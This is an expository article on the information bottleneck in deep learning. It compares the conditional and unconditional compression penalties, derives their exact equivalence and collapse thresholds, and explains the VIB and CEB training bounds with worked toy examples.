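# Penalising I(X;Z|Y) or I(X;Z): conditional and unconditional compression in the information bottleneck

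## The information bottleneck and its two compression penalties

The information bottleneck is a method from information theory, now common in machine learning, for compressing one variable while keeping the information it carries about another. In a classifier, the first variable is the input, such as a photograph, and the second is the label, such as "dog". The classifier builds an internal description of the photograph, and the method adds a training penalty that grows with how much information this description holds about the photograph. The penalty can be unconditional, measuring all of that information, or conditional, measuring only the information beyond the label. The conditional penalty is zero for a description that contains only the label.

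### The classification setting

In supervised classification, a learning algorithm receives a training set S of n examples, each an input x with its label y. The examples are independent draws from a joint distribution p(x,y), which the algorithm can access only through S. X and Y are the random input and label. The algorithm adjusts a neural network until its predictions fit the labels in S, in the hope that they will also fit new pairs from the same distribution.

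A neural network can be divided at any layer. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) calls everything before the division the encoder, written φ, and everything after it the decoder, whether or not the network was designed with that division in mind. The encoder's output for input X is the representation Z. Some encoders add random noise, so the same input can give different values of Z on different runs, and the encoder is then a probability distribution p(z|x).

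The encoder receives the input X but not the label Y, so Z depends on Y only through X. The joint distribution therefore factors as p(x,y,z) = p(x,y)·p(z|x), which is usually written as the Markov chain Y–X–Z.

A toy collection of photographs illustrates the definitions. Half show dogs and half show cats, and the label is the species. Each species comes in eight breeds, and each photograph has one of four backgrounds and one of two kinds of lighting. All combinations are equally likely and nothing else varies, so there are 2 × 8 × 4 × 2 = 128 different photographs.

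### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain the value of a variable is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits and natural logarithms in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is roughly the smallest number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine a value (Shwartz-Ziv, 2021, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*). The photographs have an entropy of 7 bits (4.85 nats), since seven questions single out one of 128. The label has an entropy of 1 bit.

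Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after one learns another variable. For the label and the representation it is

H(Y|Z) = −Σ p(y,z) log p(y|z)

Classifiers are usually trained to minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. H(Y|Z) is the lowest cross-entropy that any decoder working from Z could reach.

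The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions over the same values:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q) is zero when the distributions p and q are equal and positive otherwise. In bits, it is the average extra length needed to describe draws from p with a code designed for q. Swapping p and q usually changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

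Mutual information is one particular divergence, between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

I(X;Z) = Σ p(x,z) log [p(x,z) / (p(x)p(z))] = H(X) − H(X|Z)

The second form is easier to understand because it is the drop in uncertainty about X from learning Z. Suppose the encoder outputs only the breed. Eight photographs share each breed (four backgrounds times two kinds of lighting), so 3 of the 7 bits of uncertainty remain and I(X;Z) is 4 bits.

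Conditional mutual information repeats this calculation inside each class and averages over the classes:

I(X;Z|Y) = Σ p(y) Σ p(x,z|y) log [p(x,z|y) / (p(x|y)p(z|y))] = H(X|Y) − H(X|Z,Y)

Someone who knows that a photograph shows a dog still has 6 bits of uncertainty about which of 64 photographs it is. Learning the breed reduces this to 3 bits, so I(X;Z|Y) for the breed encoder is 6 − 3 = 3 bits.

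The remaining quantity is the label information, I(Y;Z). The data processing inequality, a basic theorem about Markov chains, implies that I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), so no encoder can produce a Z with more information about the label than X contains.

### Sufficiency, minimality and the generalisation gap

A representation is sufficient when it reaches that cap, I(Y;Z) = I(X;Y), or equivalently when I(X;Y|Z) = 0, meaning that the input provides no further information about the label once Z is known. The breed encoder is sufficient because a breed determines a species. An encoder that copies the photograph unchanged is also sufficient, so Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, reject label information as a training goal on its own, since Z = X maximises it without producing a useful representation.

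Minimality rules out the copy, since a sufficient representation is minimal only if one can compute it from every other sufficient representation. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, give the equivalent condition that minimal representations have the lowest I(X;Z) among all sufficient ones. In the toy collection, the species itself is minimal. One can work it out from the breed or the whole photograph, but cannot work out either of those from the species.

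That answer is simple because each photograph has exactly one correct label, a case called deterministic labels. If half the annotators called a blurry picture a dog and half called it a cat, a sufficient representation would have to preserve those odds, so recording only the species would not be enough.

None of this yet concerns learning from a finite sample. For that the central quantity is the generalisation gap, the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data. With f for the trained network and ℓ for the loss on one example, Kawaguchi and colleagues write it as

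Δ(S) = E[ℓ(f(X),Y)] − (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ),yᵢ)

A small generalisation gap is useful only if the training loss is also low, because a network that guesses at random on all data has no gap. A network that has memorised its training set has a very low training loss but may have a large gap.

Compression is appealing because it might reduce overfitting. Suppose most dogs in a small training set happen to stand on grass. If the representation records the background, the decoder can use grass as evidence for "dog", which lowers the training loss but doesn't help on new photographs. If the representation drops the background, the decoder can't make that mistake. This intuition is far from a theorem, partly because the encoder learns from the same unrepresentative sample.

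### From speech codes to deep networks

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) starts from a gap in rate-distortion theory, the theory of lossy compression. Rate-distortion theory gives the fewest bits needed to reproduce a signal within a given level of distortion, but someone must first choose the distortion measure, and that choice determines which features of the signal matter. In the paper's speech example, a transcript has orders of magnitude lower entropy than the sound wave and keeps all the words, but it loses the speaker's voice, which matters if the task is to identify the speaker.

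Their solution was to let a second variable settle what matters. One picks Y (the words, or the speaker's identity) and looks for a short code Z for X that preserves as much information about Y as possible. They measured the cost of the code by I(X;Z), since an encoder with that much information sorts the inputs into about 2^I(X;Z) distinguishable groups. For the breed encoder this gives 2⁴ = 16, the number of breeds. The trade-off then becomes a single objective to minimise:

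H(Y|Z) + β·I(X;Z)

Tishby and colleagues attached the weight to the label information instead, so their β is the reciprocal of the one used here. When our β is zero, only prediction counts, and raising it forces more compression. The best encoder assigns input x to code z with probability proportional to p(z)·exp(−D(p(y|x)‖p(y|z))/β), so inputs with similar label probabilities tend to share a code. The divergence in that formula acts as the distortion measure, and it comes out of the optimisation rather than being chosen in advance. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that Witsenhausen and Wyner had posed essentially the same problem in 1975, as a tool for a proof about common information.

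The 1999 method alternates between a few equations until they agree. It needs the full table of probabilities p(x,y), which is practical for clustering words but not for photographs. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the idea to deep networks as a theory of what the layers do. Each layer computes its output from the previous one, so the layers form a Markov chain, and later layers cannot recover label information that an earlier one loses. They argued that a good layer approximates a minimal sufficient statistic. They also adapted earlier finite-sample bounds that loosen as 2^I(X;Z) grows, and concluded that compression is "necessary for generalization".

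That conclusion is stronger than the argument behind it. The bounds are worst-case upper limits, and a loose upper limit does not prevent a network with a large I(X;Z) from generalising well. The paper also reports no training experiments. (Its own "generalization gap" is a different quantity from Δ(S): it measures how much label information the network's output misses, compared with the best that the finite-sample bound allows.)

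Alemi and colleagues made the objective trainable with the variational information bottleneck (VIB). Their encoder maps each image to a Gaussian distribution, from which the network draws Z at random, and they replaced the two intractable information terms with bounds that gradient descent can optimise. In their test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a heavy penalty on I(X;Z) removed information about the label along with other information about the image. Telling ten equally likely digits apart takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Once β passed roughly 0.01, I(X;Z) fell below that figure and the error rate rose sharply.

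### Taking the label out of the penalty

The MNIST result follows from what I(X;Z) counts. Some of the information that Z holds about the input is information about the label, and the unconditional penalty charges for it at the same rate as for the rest. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, a proposal he had first circulated in 2018, penalises I(X;Z|Y) in its place:

H(Y|Z) + λ·I(X;Z|Y)

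He called this objective the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB). Networks train on a variational version that, like VIB, replaces the information terms with computable bounds. Amjad and Geiger (2019) also replaced I(X;Z) with I(X;Z|Y) in *Class-Conditional Compression and Disentanglement*, a draft on work in progress, to learn representations that suit a naive Bayes classifier.

For the toy photographs the two penalties come out as follows, in bits.

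| What Z records | Label information | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lighting | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Species | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Breed | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Breed and background | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| The whole photograph | 1 | 7 | 6 |

The unconditional penalty, I(X;Z), counts one bit for lighting and one bit for species, although lighting is irrelevant to the task and species is the label. The conditional penalty, I(X;Z|Y), does not count species. It counts only variation within a class, such as the breed of dog, the background and the lighting. The last two columns differ by exactly the label information, I(Y;Z), by the chain rule for mutual information and the Markov chain.

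Fischer's argument for penalising I(X;Z|Y) also concerns the value that compression should aim for. He defines an ideal called the Minimum Necessary Information, the point where I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z). At this point Z holds all the information the input has about the label (which he calls "necessity" and others call sufficiency) and nothing else. In the toy collection, all three quantities equal 1 bit there. If one could measure I(X;Z) during training and found it to be 4 bits, that value alone would not be enough to tell how much was excess, because I(X;Z) can lie anywhere from 0 to H(X). A value of 3 bits for I(X;Z|Y) would be enough, because its ideal value is always zero. Similarly, Kawaguchi and colleagues call I(X;Z|Y) the superfluous information because it can reach zero without destroying the label information, whereas I(X;Z) cannot.

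I(X;Z|Y) can be zero while Z keeps all the label information only when the labels are deterministic, or very nearly so. Fischer considers this a mild restriction, since common image datasets attach a single label to each distinct image. Which information counts as superfluous also depends on the chosen label. A veterinary service that later wants to identify breeds would need the 3 bits about breed.

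It is also less clear than the table suggests that the choice of penalty affects training. With both weights set to 0.1, the species encoder scores 0.1 under the unconditional objective and 0 under the conditional one, the breed encoder 0.4 and 0.3, the full copy 0.7 and 0.6, and the encoder that records nothing 1 under both. The two objectives rank all six encoders in the same order. *A Comparison of Variational Bounds for the Information Bottleneck Functional* (Geiger and Fischer, 2020) accordingly describes the conditional version as an equivalent formulation of the original, while Kawaguchi and colleagues call the replacement of I(X;Z) by I(X;Z|Y) "qualitatively significant" for the theory of generalisation. Does subtracting the label information from the penalty change what a network learns, or how well it generalises?

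## How the two penalties are related exactly

If a network could compute both information terms exactly, choosing a penalty would amount to choosing a weight. For any β below 1, a weight of β on I(X;Z) and a weight of β/(1−β) on I(X;Z|Y) favour the same encoders. This follows from one identity, which also shows that the two penalties differ at very large weights and in what their values mean.

### The identity

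The proof expands I(X,Y;Z), the information that Z holds about the input and the label together. The chain rule for mutual information lets either variable come first:

I(X,Y;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y)

I(X,Y;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z|X)

The encoder works from the input alone, so given X, the value of Z is independent of the label and I(Y;Z|X) = 0. Equating the two lines gives

I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y)

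Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* that the proof does not need deterministic labels. It needs only the Markov chain Y–X–Z, and an encoder that also received the label as input would violate this condition.

### Converting one weight into the other

The data fix H(Y), and H(Y|Z) = H(Y) − I(Y;Z). Substituting this and the identity into the two objectives gives

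H(Y|Z) + β·I(X;Z) = H(Y) − (1−β)·I(Y;Z) + β·I(X;Z|Y)

H(Y|Z) + λ·I(X;Z|Y) = H(Y) − I(Y;Z) + λ·I(X;Z|Y)

Both right-hand sides reward label information and charge for everything else. Which encoder wins depends only on the ratio of the charge to the reward, which is β/(1−β) in the first line and λ in the second. Setting λ = β/(1−β), or equivalently β = λ/(1+λ), makes the ratios equal, and then

H(Y|Z) + β·I(X;Z) = (1−β)·[H(Y|Z) + λ·I(X;Z|Y)] + β·H(Y)

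For β below 1, the factor (1−β) is positive and the last term is constant, so the two objectives have the same minimisers and their gradients point in the same direction everywhere. We can check the relation with the breed encoder from the toy photographs. With β = 0.1, its unconditional objective is 0.4. The matching λ is 1/9, which gives a conditional objective of 3/9, and 0.9 × 3/9 + 0.1 = 0.4.

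Setting β and λ to the same value gives the two penalties different strengths. An experiment that sets both to 0.5 compares β = 0.5 with the equivalent of β = 0.33, so some of any difference in the results could come from compression strength. The mismatch hardly matters at small weights, since β = 0.01 corresponds to λ = 0.0101.

Fischer instead puts the weight on I(Y;Z), minimising I(X;Z|Y) − γ·I(Y;Z). Dividing by γ gives λ = 1/γ. He reports results in terms of ρ = log γ, so λ = e^(−ρ) and β = 1/(1+e^ρ), and a larger ρ means weaker compression.

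| ρ | γ | λ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

All of this concerns the exact information terms. Networks train on bounds, and the bounds do not obey the identity.

### A worked example with three bits

Let X be three fair, independent coin flips, and let Y be the first flip. The other two flips are nuisance variables. The table gives the quantities in bits for four encoders, and both objectives at the matching weights β = 0.5 and λ = 1.

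| Z | I(Y;Z) | I(X;Z) | I(X;Z\|Y) | Objective, β = 0.5 | Objective, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (all three bits) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Y (the first bit) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One nuisance bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The label and the nuisance bit have the same I(X;Z) but different I(X;Z|Y), like species and lighting in the toy photographs. Zhang and colleagues use a two-bit version of this comparison to argue that a regulariser which depends only on I(X;Z) cannot control within-class information separately. This is true of the penalty alone, but the training objective also includes the prediction term H(Y|Z), which is a full bit lower for the label. Both objectives therefore rank the label first and the nuisance bit joint last. Zhang and colleagues also give the reverse example, in which the conditional penalty is zero for both a constant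 and a copy of the label, but the prediction term separates these too.

An averaging argument shows why the best encoder ignores the nuisance bits. *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (Armstrong, 2026) starts with a summary of the input that contains all the input's information about the label, then averages an arbitrary encoder over all inputs that share the same summary. The averaged encoder keeps exactly the same label information, and I(X;Z) falls by exactly the information that Z held about X beyond the summary. With deterministic labels, the label itself can serve as the summary, so I(X;Z) falls by I(X;Z|Y), which is exactly the number of bits that can be removed without losing label information. For the full copy in the table, averaging means outputting a random triple with the correct first bit, which leaves I(Y;Z) at 1 bit and cuts I(X;Z) from 3 bits to 1.

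If the label is now flipped with probability 0.1, Y agrees with the first bit of X 90% of the time. A bit with a 10% chance of being wrong has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so I(X;Y) drops to 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The flip isn't part of the encoder's input, so the encoder can no longer output Y, and the best it can do is output the first bit of X.

| Z | I(Y;Z) | I(X;Z) | I(X;Z\|Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
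| X (all three bits) | 0.531 | 3 | 2.469 |
| The true first bit | 0.531 | 1 | 0.469 |
| One nuisance bit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true first bit contains no nuisance, yet I(X;Z|Y) is 0.469. Someone who has seen only the noisy label still learns about the input from the true bit, which shows whether the label was flipped. Armstrong's averaging can't remove this remainder, because the summary here has to be the true bit rather than the noisy label.

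### When training collapses to a constant

A heavy enough penalty makes it optimal to ignore the input altogether. The threshold comes from comparing encoders with a constant Z, which scores H(Y) under both objectives. An encoder beats that under the unconditional objective when

H(Y) − I(Y;Z) + β·I(X;Z) < H(Y)

which rearranges to I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z) > β. Some encoder therefore beats the constant as long as β is below the largest value that this ratio can take over all encoders, and none does once β is above it. The data processing inequality caps the ratio at 1, and label noise lowers the cap.

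For a bit that flips with probability δ, *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) gives the cap as (1−2δ)², a result that goes back to Ahlswede and Gács (1976). With δ = 0.1, the cap is 0.64. Encoding the nuisance bits can't raise it, because that adds to I(X;Z) but not to I(Y;Z). Collapse therefore begins at β = 0.64.

The threshold is higher than 0.531, the ratio of label information to input information for an encoder that passes on the true first bit unchanged (0.531 bits about the label for 1 bit about the input). That encoder does worse than a constant one once β exceeds 0.531, but an encoder that randomly flips the bit before passing it on gets more label information per bit about the input. The ratio rises to 0.60 with 10% extra flips, 0.62 with 20% and 0.638 with 40%. As the extra flips approach 50%, both information terms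 shrink to zero and the ratio approaches 0.64. The best encoder just below the threshold therefore reveals almost nothing, and it reveals more as β falls.

The same comparison gives the conditional threshold. An encoder beats a constant encoder when I(Y;Z) > λ·I(X;Z|Y). By the identity, this is equivalent to r/(1−r) > λ, where r = I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z). Since r is at most 0.64, collapse begins at λ = 0.64/0.36 ≈ 1.78, matching the conversion formula at β = 0.64. This corresponds to ρ ≈ −0.58 on Fischer's scale.

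Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, studied this threshold for trained networks. Their weight multiplies the label information, so it is the reciprocal of the β used here. (They also relate their weight, which they call β, to Fischer's γ with a sign slip, writing γ = β + 1 instead of γ = β − 1.) For two equally common classes with 10% of labels flipped, their formula guarantees that learning is possible when their weight exceeds 1/0.64, which agrees with the bound above. They then trained VIB networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones with 20% of labels flipped. The formula puts collapse at β = 0.6² = 0.36, but the networks stayed at chance until β came down to about 0.31, so they collapsed at a slightly smaller β than the theory requires. Networks with 128 units per hidden layer collapsed at smaller β than networks with 512. Wu and colleagues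 attribute this to capacity, because the limitations of a network too small for the task can't be distinguished from noise in the data.

Heavy noise makes the threshold tiny. They report transitions at a weight of around 500 in their notation, which is β = 0.002. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they predicted a threshold of β = 0.954 with 20% label noise, and the networks began to learn almost exactly there. Average noise is a poor guide to the threshold, which in their analysis is determined by the largest group of examples that the model can label confidently and whose label is rare elsewhere.

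Erkip and Cover claimed in 1998 that the cap on the ratio is the square of the maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation that any function of X can have with any function of Y. *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality* (Anantharam, Gohari and colleagues, 2013) gives a counterexample in which the squared correlation is 0.6 and the true cap is about 0.6315. The squared correlation does equal the cap for symmetric label flips, but in the counterexample the noise is asymmetric, and the most efficient encoders set a flag very rarely and almost always for the same input value. When β is between 0.6 and 0.6315, no small adjustment improves on a constant Z even though better encoders exist, so gradient descent that starts near a constant Z could get stuck there.

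### Deterministic labels and the floor at zero

With deterministic labels, Z = Y has I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z), so the ratio reaches 1. The unconditional objective then collapses only for β above 1, where the coefficient (1−β) is negative and the objective penalises label information. The threshold β = 1 corresponds to infinite λ. Under the conditional objective, Z = Y scores zero and a constant Z scores H(Y) for every λ, so no λ forces collapse. This difference between the two forms is real but narrow, because λ from zero to infinity covers β from 0 to 1, and the conditional objective lacks a counterpart only to the useless range above that.

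For finite sets of inputs and labels, the ratio stays below 1 exactly when the graph linking each input to every label it can receive is connected. Polyanskiy and Wu cite this condition, which allows the ratio to reach 1 in more cases than Fischer's statement that it does so only for deterministic labels. Suppose annotators confuse cats with dogs and cars with lorries, but never an animal with a vehicle. The graph then has two separate parts, and an encoder that records only "animal" or "vehicle" has I(X;Z|Y) = 0, because even a noisy label reveals which group the image belongs to. No λ can remove that bit. If the confusion within each pair happens 10% of the time and the classes are equally common, the distinction between cats and dogs disappears at λ = 1.78, the same threshold as in the three-bit example. Wu and colleagues suggested that datasets could have several such transitions, one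 after another.

The second difference is what the penalty's value means. Fischer's minimum necessary information point, where I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z), is equivalent to two conditions. The first, I(X;Y|Z) = 0, means that Z keeps all the information X has about the label, and the second, I(X;Z|Y) = 0, means that Z contains no other information about X. Fischer plots every conceivable encoder by I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z), and they fill a parallelogram because I(X;Z) can never be less than I(Y;Z). Subtracting I(Y;Z) from the horizontal coordinate gives I(X;Z|Y) and turns the parallelogram into a rectangle, with the minimum necessary information point at the corner where the excess is zero and Z has full label information. I(X;Z|Y) therefore measures directly how many bits remain to be removed.

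That interpretation depends on the corner being reachable, and with noisy labels it usually isn't. In the three-bit example with 10% flips, reaching the corner would require all three quantities to equal 0.531 bits. But an encoder needs the whole first bit to capture all the label information, so I(X;Z) must be at least 1 bit and the excess at least 0.469 bits. An excess of 0.469 bits could therefore mean a perfectly compressed representation or one that has lost label information and kept nuisance.

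The conditional penalty also reduces label information in this case. At λ = 1 (Fischer's ρ = 0), the best encoder for the noisy example flips the true bit about 5.4% of the time. It keeps 0.70 bits about the input, of which 0.41 are label information and 0.29 are excess. Its objective is lower than that of the clean first bit (0.88 against 0.94), but it loses almost a quarter of the available 0.531 bits of label information.

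### Why the weight cannot trace the trade-off curve

Researchers often sweep the penalty's weight to get representations ranging from heavily to barely compressed. The sweep is meant to trace the trade-off curve, which plots the most label information any encoder can have for each value of I(X;Z). Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) showed in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* that the sweep fails when the input fully determines the label.

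They first showed that the curve climbs in a straight line of slope 1 to the corner where Z = Y, and is flat from there on. I(Y;Z) can't exceed I(X;Z) or H(Y), so they needed encoders that reach these limits. They used one that outputs the label with probability α and a fixed value otherwise. It depends on the input only through the label, so I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z), and raising α from 0 to 1 moves both from 0 to H(Y).

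Optimising a weighted objective selects the point where the curve's slope equals β. On this curve, every β strictly between 0 and 1 selects the same point, the corner. At β = 1 all points on the rising line are equally good, and at β = 0 all points on the flat part are. As β increases past 1, the solution jumps from the corner to the bottom of the rising line.

The conditional form has the same problem. In Fischer's rectangle, the rising line becomes the vertical edge at I(X;Z|Y) = 0, because every encoder on it has zero excess, and the flat part becomes the top edge. For every positive λ, the best encoder is at the corner where these edges meet, since the penalty is lowest and the label information highest there. Fischer suggests that ρ above 0 may capture more than the minimum necessary information and ρ below 0 less. With exact terms, deterministic labels and an unrestricted encoder, every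 ρ has the same optimum, so any variation must come from limited networks or from approximations in training.

Kolchinsky and colleagues repaired the unconditional objective by squaring the penalty. Minimising H(Y|Z) + β·I(X;Z)² selects a single point for each β, even when the trade-off curve is a straight line. In the three-bit example, β = 1 selects the encoders with I(X;Z) = 0.5 bits, and β = 2 those with 0.25. Squaring does not help with the conditional penalty. The corner Z = Y has I(X;Z|Y) = 0, so it is optimal for every weight, whether the penalty is squared or passed through any other increasing function. The two penalties differ here because they are equivalent only when the penalty enters the objective linearly.

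It's not obvious that the intermediate points are useful. An encoder that forgets the label at random is also optimal at every point on the rising line, and it captures no similarity between classes. For example, it does not merge border collies with golden retrievers before merging either with teapots, as one might hope a compressed representation of photographs would.

Noisy labels can restore the sweep. The curve bends everywhere if every input has some chance of receiving every label, as in the 10% flip example. *An Information Criterion for Controlled Disentanglement of Multimodal Data* (2024), which uses a second kind of data in place of the label, proves that on a strictly bending curve each weight on the conditional penalty gives a different point, and that a heavier penalty lowers both I(X;Z) and the label information. In the flip example, λ near 0 gives the clean first bit, λ =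 1 gives the blurred bit with 0.70 bits, and λ = 1.78 gives nothing.

Most real classification data are deterministic or nearly so, since a training image usually carries one label even where annotators would disagree. Kolchinsky and colleagues also proved that small departures from determinism don't help much, because if the labels are within ε of deterministic, all the weighted solutions lie within order −ε log ε of the corner.

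Their third result concerns the layers of a deep network. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had proposed in 2017 that successive layers trade label information for compression. But if a network classifies every training example correctly, its last layer must contain all H(Y) bits of label information about those examples. Every earlier layer must contain them too, since later layers can't recover what earlier ones lose. The layers can then differ only in compression. By the identity, I(X;Z) and I(X;Z|Y) measured on the training data differ by H(Y) at every layer, so they rank the layers in the same order.

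### Using both penalties at once

Zhang and colleagues propose to train with both penalties, on the grounds that a single weight ties the reward for label information to the charge for everything else. With exact terms and weights β1 on I(X;Z) and β2 on I(X;Z|Y), the identity gives

H(Y|Z) + β1·I(X;Z) + β2·I(X;Z|Y) = H(Y) − (1−β1)·I(Y;Z) + (β1+β2)·I(X;Z|Y)

For β1 below 1, dividing by (1−β1) leaves the ordinary conditional objective with

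λ = (β1+β2)/(1−β1)

The objective depends on only two independent quantities, I(Y;Z) and I(X;Z|Y), and rescaling it doesn't change its minimisers, so only the ratio of the coefficients on these two quantities matters. For instance, weights of 0.1 on I(X;Z) and 0.3 on I(X;Z|Y) are equivalent to λ = 0.44 alone, or to β = 0.31 alone. Using both penalties therefore reaches no new solutions, and any benefit in experiments has to come from the bounds or the optimisation.

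The argument no longer applies to their general formulation, which conditions on a variable C that may group several labels together. Suppose C says only "animal" or "vehicle" while Y names the species or the make, with deterministic labels. Each bit about the group adds β1 to the penalty, because the conditional term does not count it, and each further bit about the label adds β1 + β2. If β1 is below 1 and the sum is above 1, the best encoder keeps the group and drops the finer label. With deterministic labels, penalising I(X;Z|Y) or I(X;Z) cannot produce that result, since the first keeps the whole label at any λ and the second keeps all of it or none at any β other than 1.

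## Trainable versions of the two penalties

The conversion between β and λ holds for the exact information terms, which a deep network cannot compute. VIB and CEB train on upper bounds instead. Each bound exceeds its information term by some amount, called the slack, and the two slacks usually differ. A VIB network and a CEB network can therefore learn different representations even when their β and λ match under the conversion.

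### Why a network cannot compute either term

Both penalties are average divergences, with E for the average over inputs and labels:

I(X;Z) = E D(p(z|x)‖p(z))

I(X;Z|Y) = E D(p(z|x)‖p(z|y))

The second line relies on the Markov chain Y–X–Z, which makes p(z|x,y) the same as p(z|x). That distribution is easy to obtain, because the encoder outputs its parameters. The distribution of Z over all inputs, p(z), and its distribution over all inputs of one class, p(z|y), are hard to compute. Evaluating p(z) at a single point means averaging p(z|x) over every possible input. Approximating it with a training set of 50,000 images still means averaging 50,000 densities for each sampled z, and every weight update changes all of them. Alemi and colleagues name two exceptions, when X, Y and Z are all discrete and when they are jointly Gaussian, but photographs passing through a deep network fit neither.

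Amjad and Geiger point out that the information terms are infinite for a deterministic network with continuously distributed inputs. VIB and CEB avoid this problem because their encoders are stochastic. Fischer reports that he almost never saw numerical instability with stochastic encoders.

### Two upper bounds and their slack

The way around p(z) is to replace it with a distribution r(z) that is easy to evaluate, called a label-free prior. Multiplying and dividing by p(z) inside the logarithm gives

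E log [p(z|x)/r(z)] = E log [p(z|x)/p(z)] + E log [p(z)/r(z)]

and the three terms are

E D(p(z|x)‖r(z)) = I(X;Z) + D(p(z)‖r(z))

The left-hand side is the VIB penalty. It equals I(X;Z) plus D(p(z)‖r(z)), which is never negative, so the penalty is an upper bound on I(X;Z). The two are equal only if the prior r(z) matches p(z), the distribution of Z that the encoder produces.

The same step with one prior per class, r(z|y), gives the CEB penalty:

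E D(p(z|x)‖r(z|y)) = I(X;Z|Y) + E D(p(z|y)‖r(z|y))

Here the slack is the average mismatch between each class's prior and the distribution of Z within that class.

The prediction term needs a bound too, because p(y|z) also depends on all inputs. Ordinary cross-entropy already provides one. If the decoder assigns probability q(y|z) to label y, the cross-entropy equals H(Y|Z) + E D(p(y|z)‖q(y|z)). The two training losses are then

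VIB: E[−log q(y|z)] + β·E D(p(z|x)‖r(z))

CEB: E[−log q(y|z)] + λ·E D(p(z|x)‖r(z|y))

The slack matters because it depends on the encoder. Training can lower the VIB loss by removing information from Z or by reshaping p(z) to resemble r(z). *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) describes the gap left by a fixed prior as an uncontrolled form of regularisation on top of the information bottleneck. Citing earlier work by Tschannen and colleagues, it concludes that gains from VIB are hard to attribute to compression alone.

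The slack can be large in practice. On MNIST, Alemi and colleagues got their best results where the penalty was on the order of 10 to 100 bits. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so Z can carry at most log₂ 60,000, or about 15.9 bits, of information about which one it came from, and any part of the penalty above that on those images is slack.

### One training step

Zha, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck*, set out the CEB training procedure for networks whose units communicate in discrete pulses. Apart from the pulses, a step is the same in an ordinary network:

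1. The encoder computes a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² for each coordinate j of Z.
2. The program samples zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ, where εⱼ is standard normal noise. The noise does not depend on the network's weights, so gradients flow through μⱼ and σⱼ as through any other layer.
3. The decoder turns z into class probabilities, which give the cross-entropy.
4. The program computes the penalty from a formula for the divergence between two Gaussians, where the prior has mean mⱼ and variance sⱼ²:

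   ½ Σⱼ [log(sⱼ²/σⱼ²) + (σⱼ² + (μⱼ − mⱼ)²)/sⱼ² − 1]

5. Gradient descent updates the encoder, the decoder and, if the prior is learned, its means and variances.

With Gaussian priors, VIB and CEB differ only in step 4. VIB uses the same m and s for every image, and Alemi and colleagues fixed them at 0 and 1 in their MNIST experiments. CEB looks up the m and s for the image's label.

CEB uses the label only in the training loss, so the network can classify new images without it. Zha and colleagues drop the priors after training. Some implementations also drop the noise and pass the mean to the decoder. Alemi and colleagues tried averaging the predictions over 12 random draws of Z.

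Zha and colleagues learn a Gaussian prior for each class, initialising every mean near 0 and every variance near 1. The CEB penalty therefore starts out almost the same as the VIB penalty with a standard normal prior. As the cross-entropy pushes the classes apart, each prior moves with its class. For a fixed encoder, the best Gaussian prior for a class has the mean and variance of Z in that class.

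### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that Z is a single number and that dogs and cats are equally common. Across the photographs in each class, the encoder's means follow a Gaussian with variance 0.25, centred on +2 for cats and −2 for dogs. The encoder then adds Gaussian noise of variance 0.25, so within each class Z is Gaussian with variance 0.5.

The information within a class is

I(X;Z|Y) = ½ ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.347 nats

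CEB with priors centred on ±2 and variance 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.347 nats, which equals I(X;Z|Y) because these priors match the distribution of Z in each class. A Gaussian prior can match this distribution only if Z is Gaussian within the class. If the encoder's means in each class sat at two points, 0.5 either side of the class centre, the variances and the CEB penalty would be the same, but the true information would be about 0.337 nats. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) derives an upper bound on I(X;Z|Y) that becomes an equality when Z is Gaussian within each class.

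I(X;Z) is the sum of I(X;Z|Y) and I(Y;Z). The label's entropy is 0.693 nats, and the classes overlap so little that only 0.007 nats of it remain once Z is known, so I(Y;Z) is 0.686 nats. I(X;Z) is therefore 0.347 + 0.686, or about 1.03 nats.

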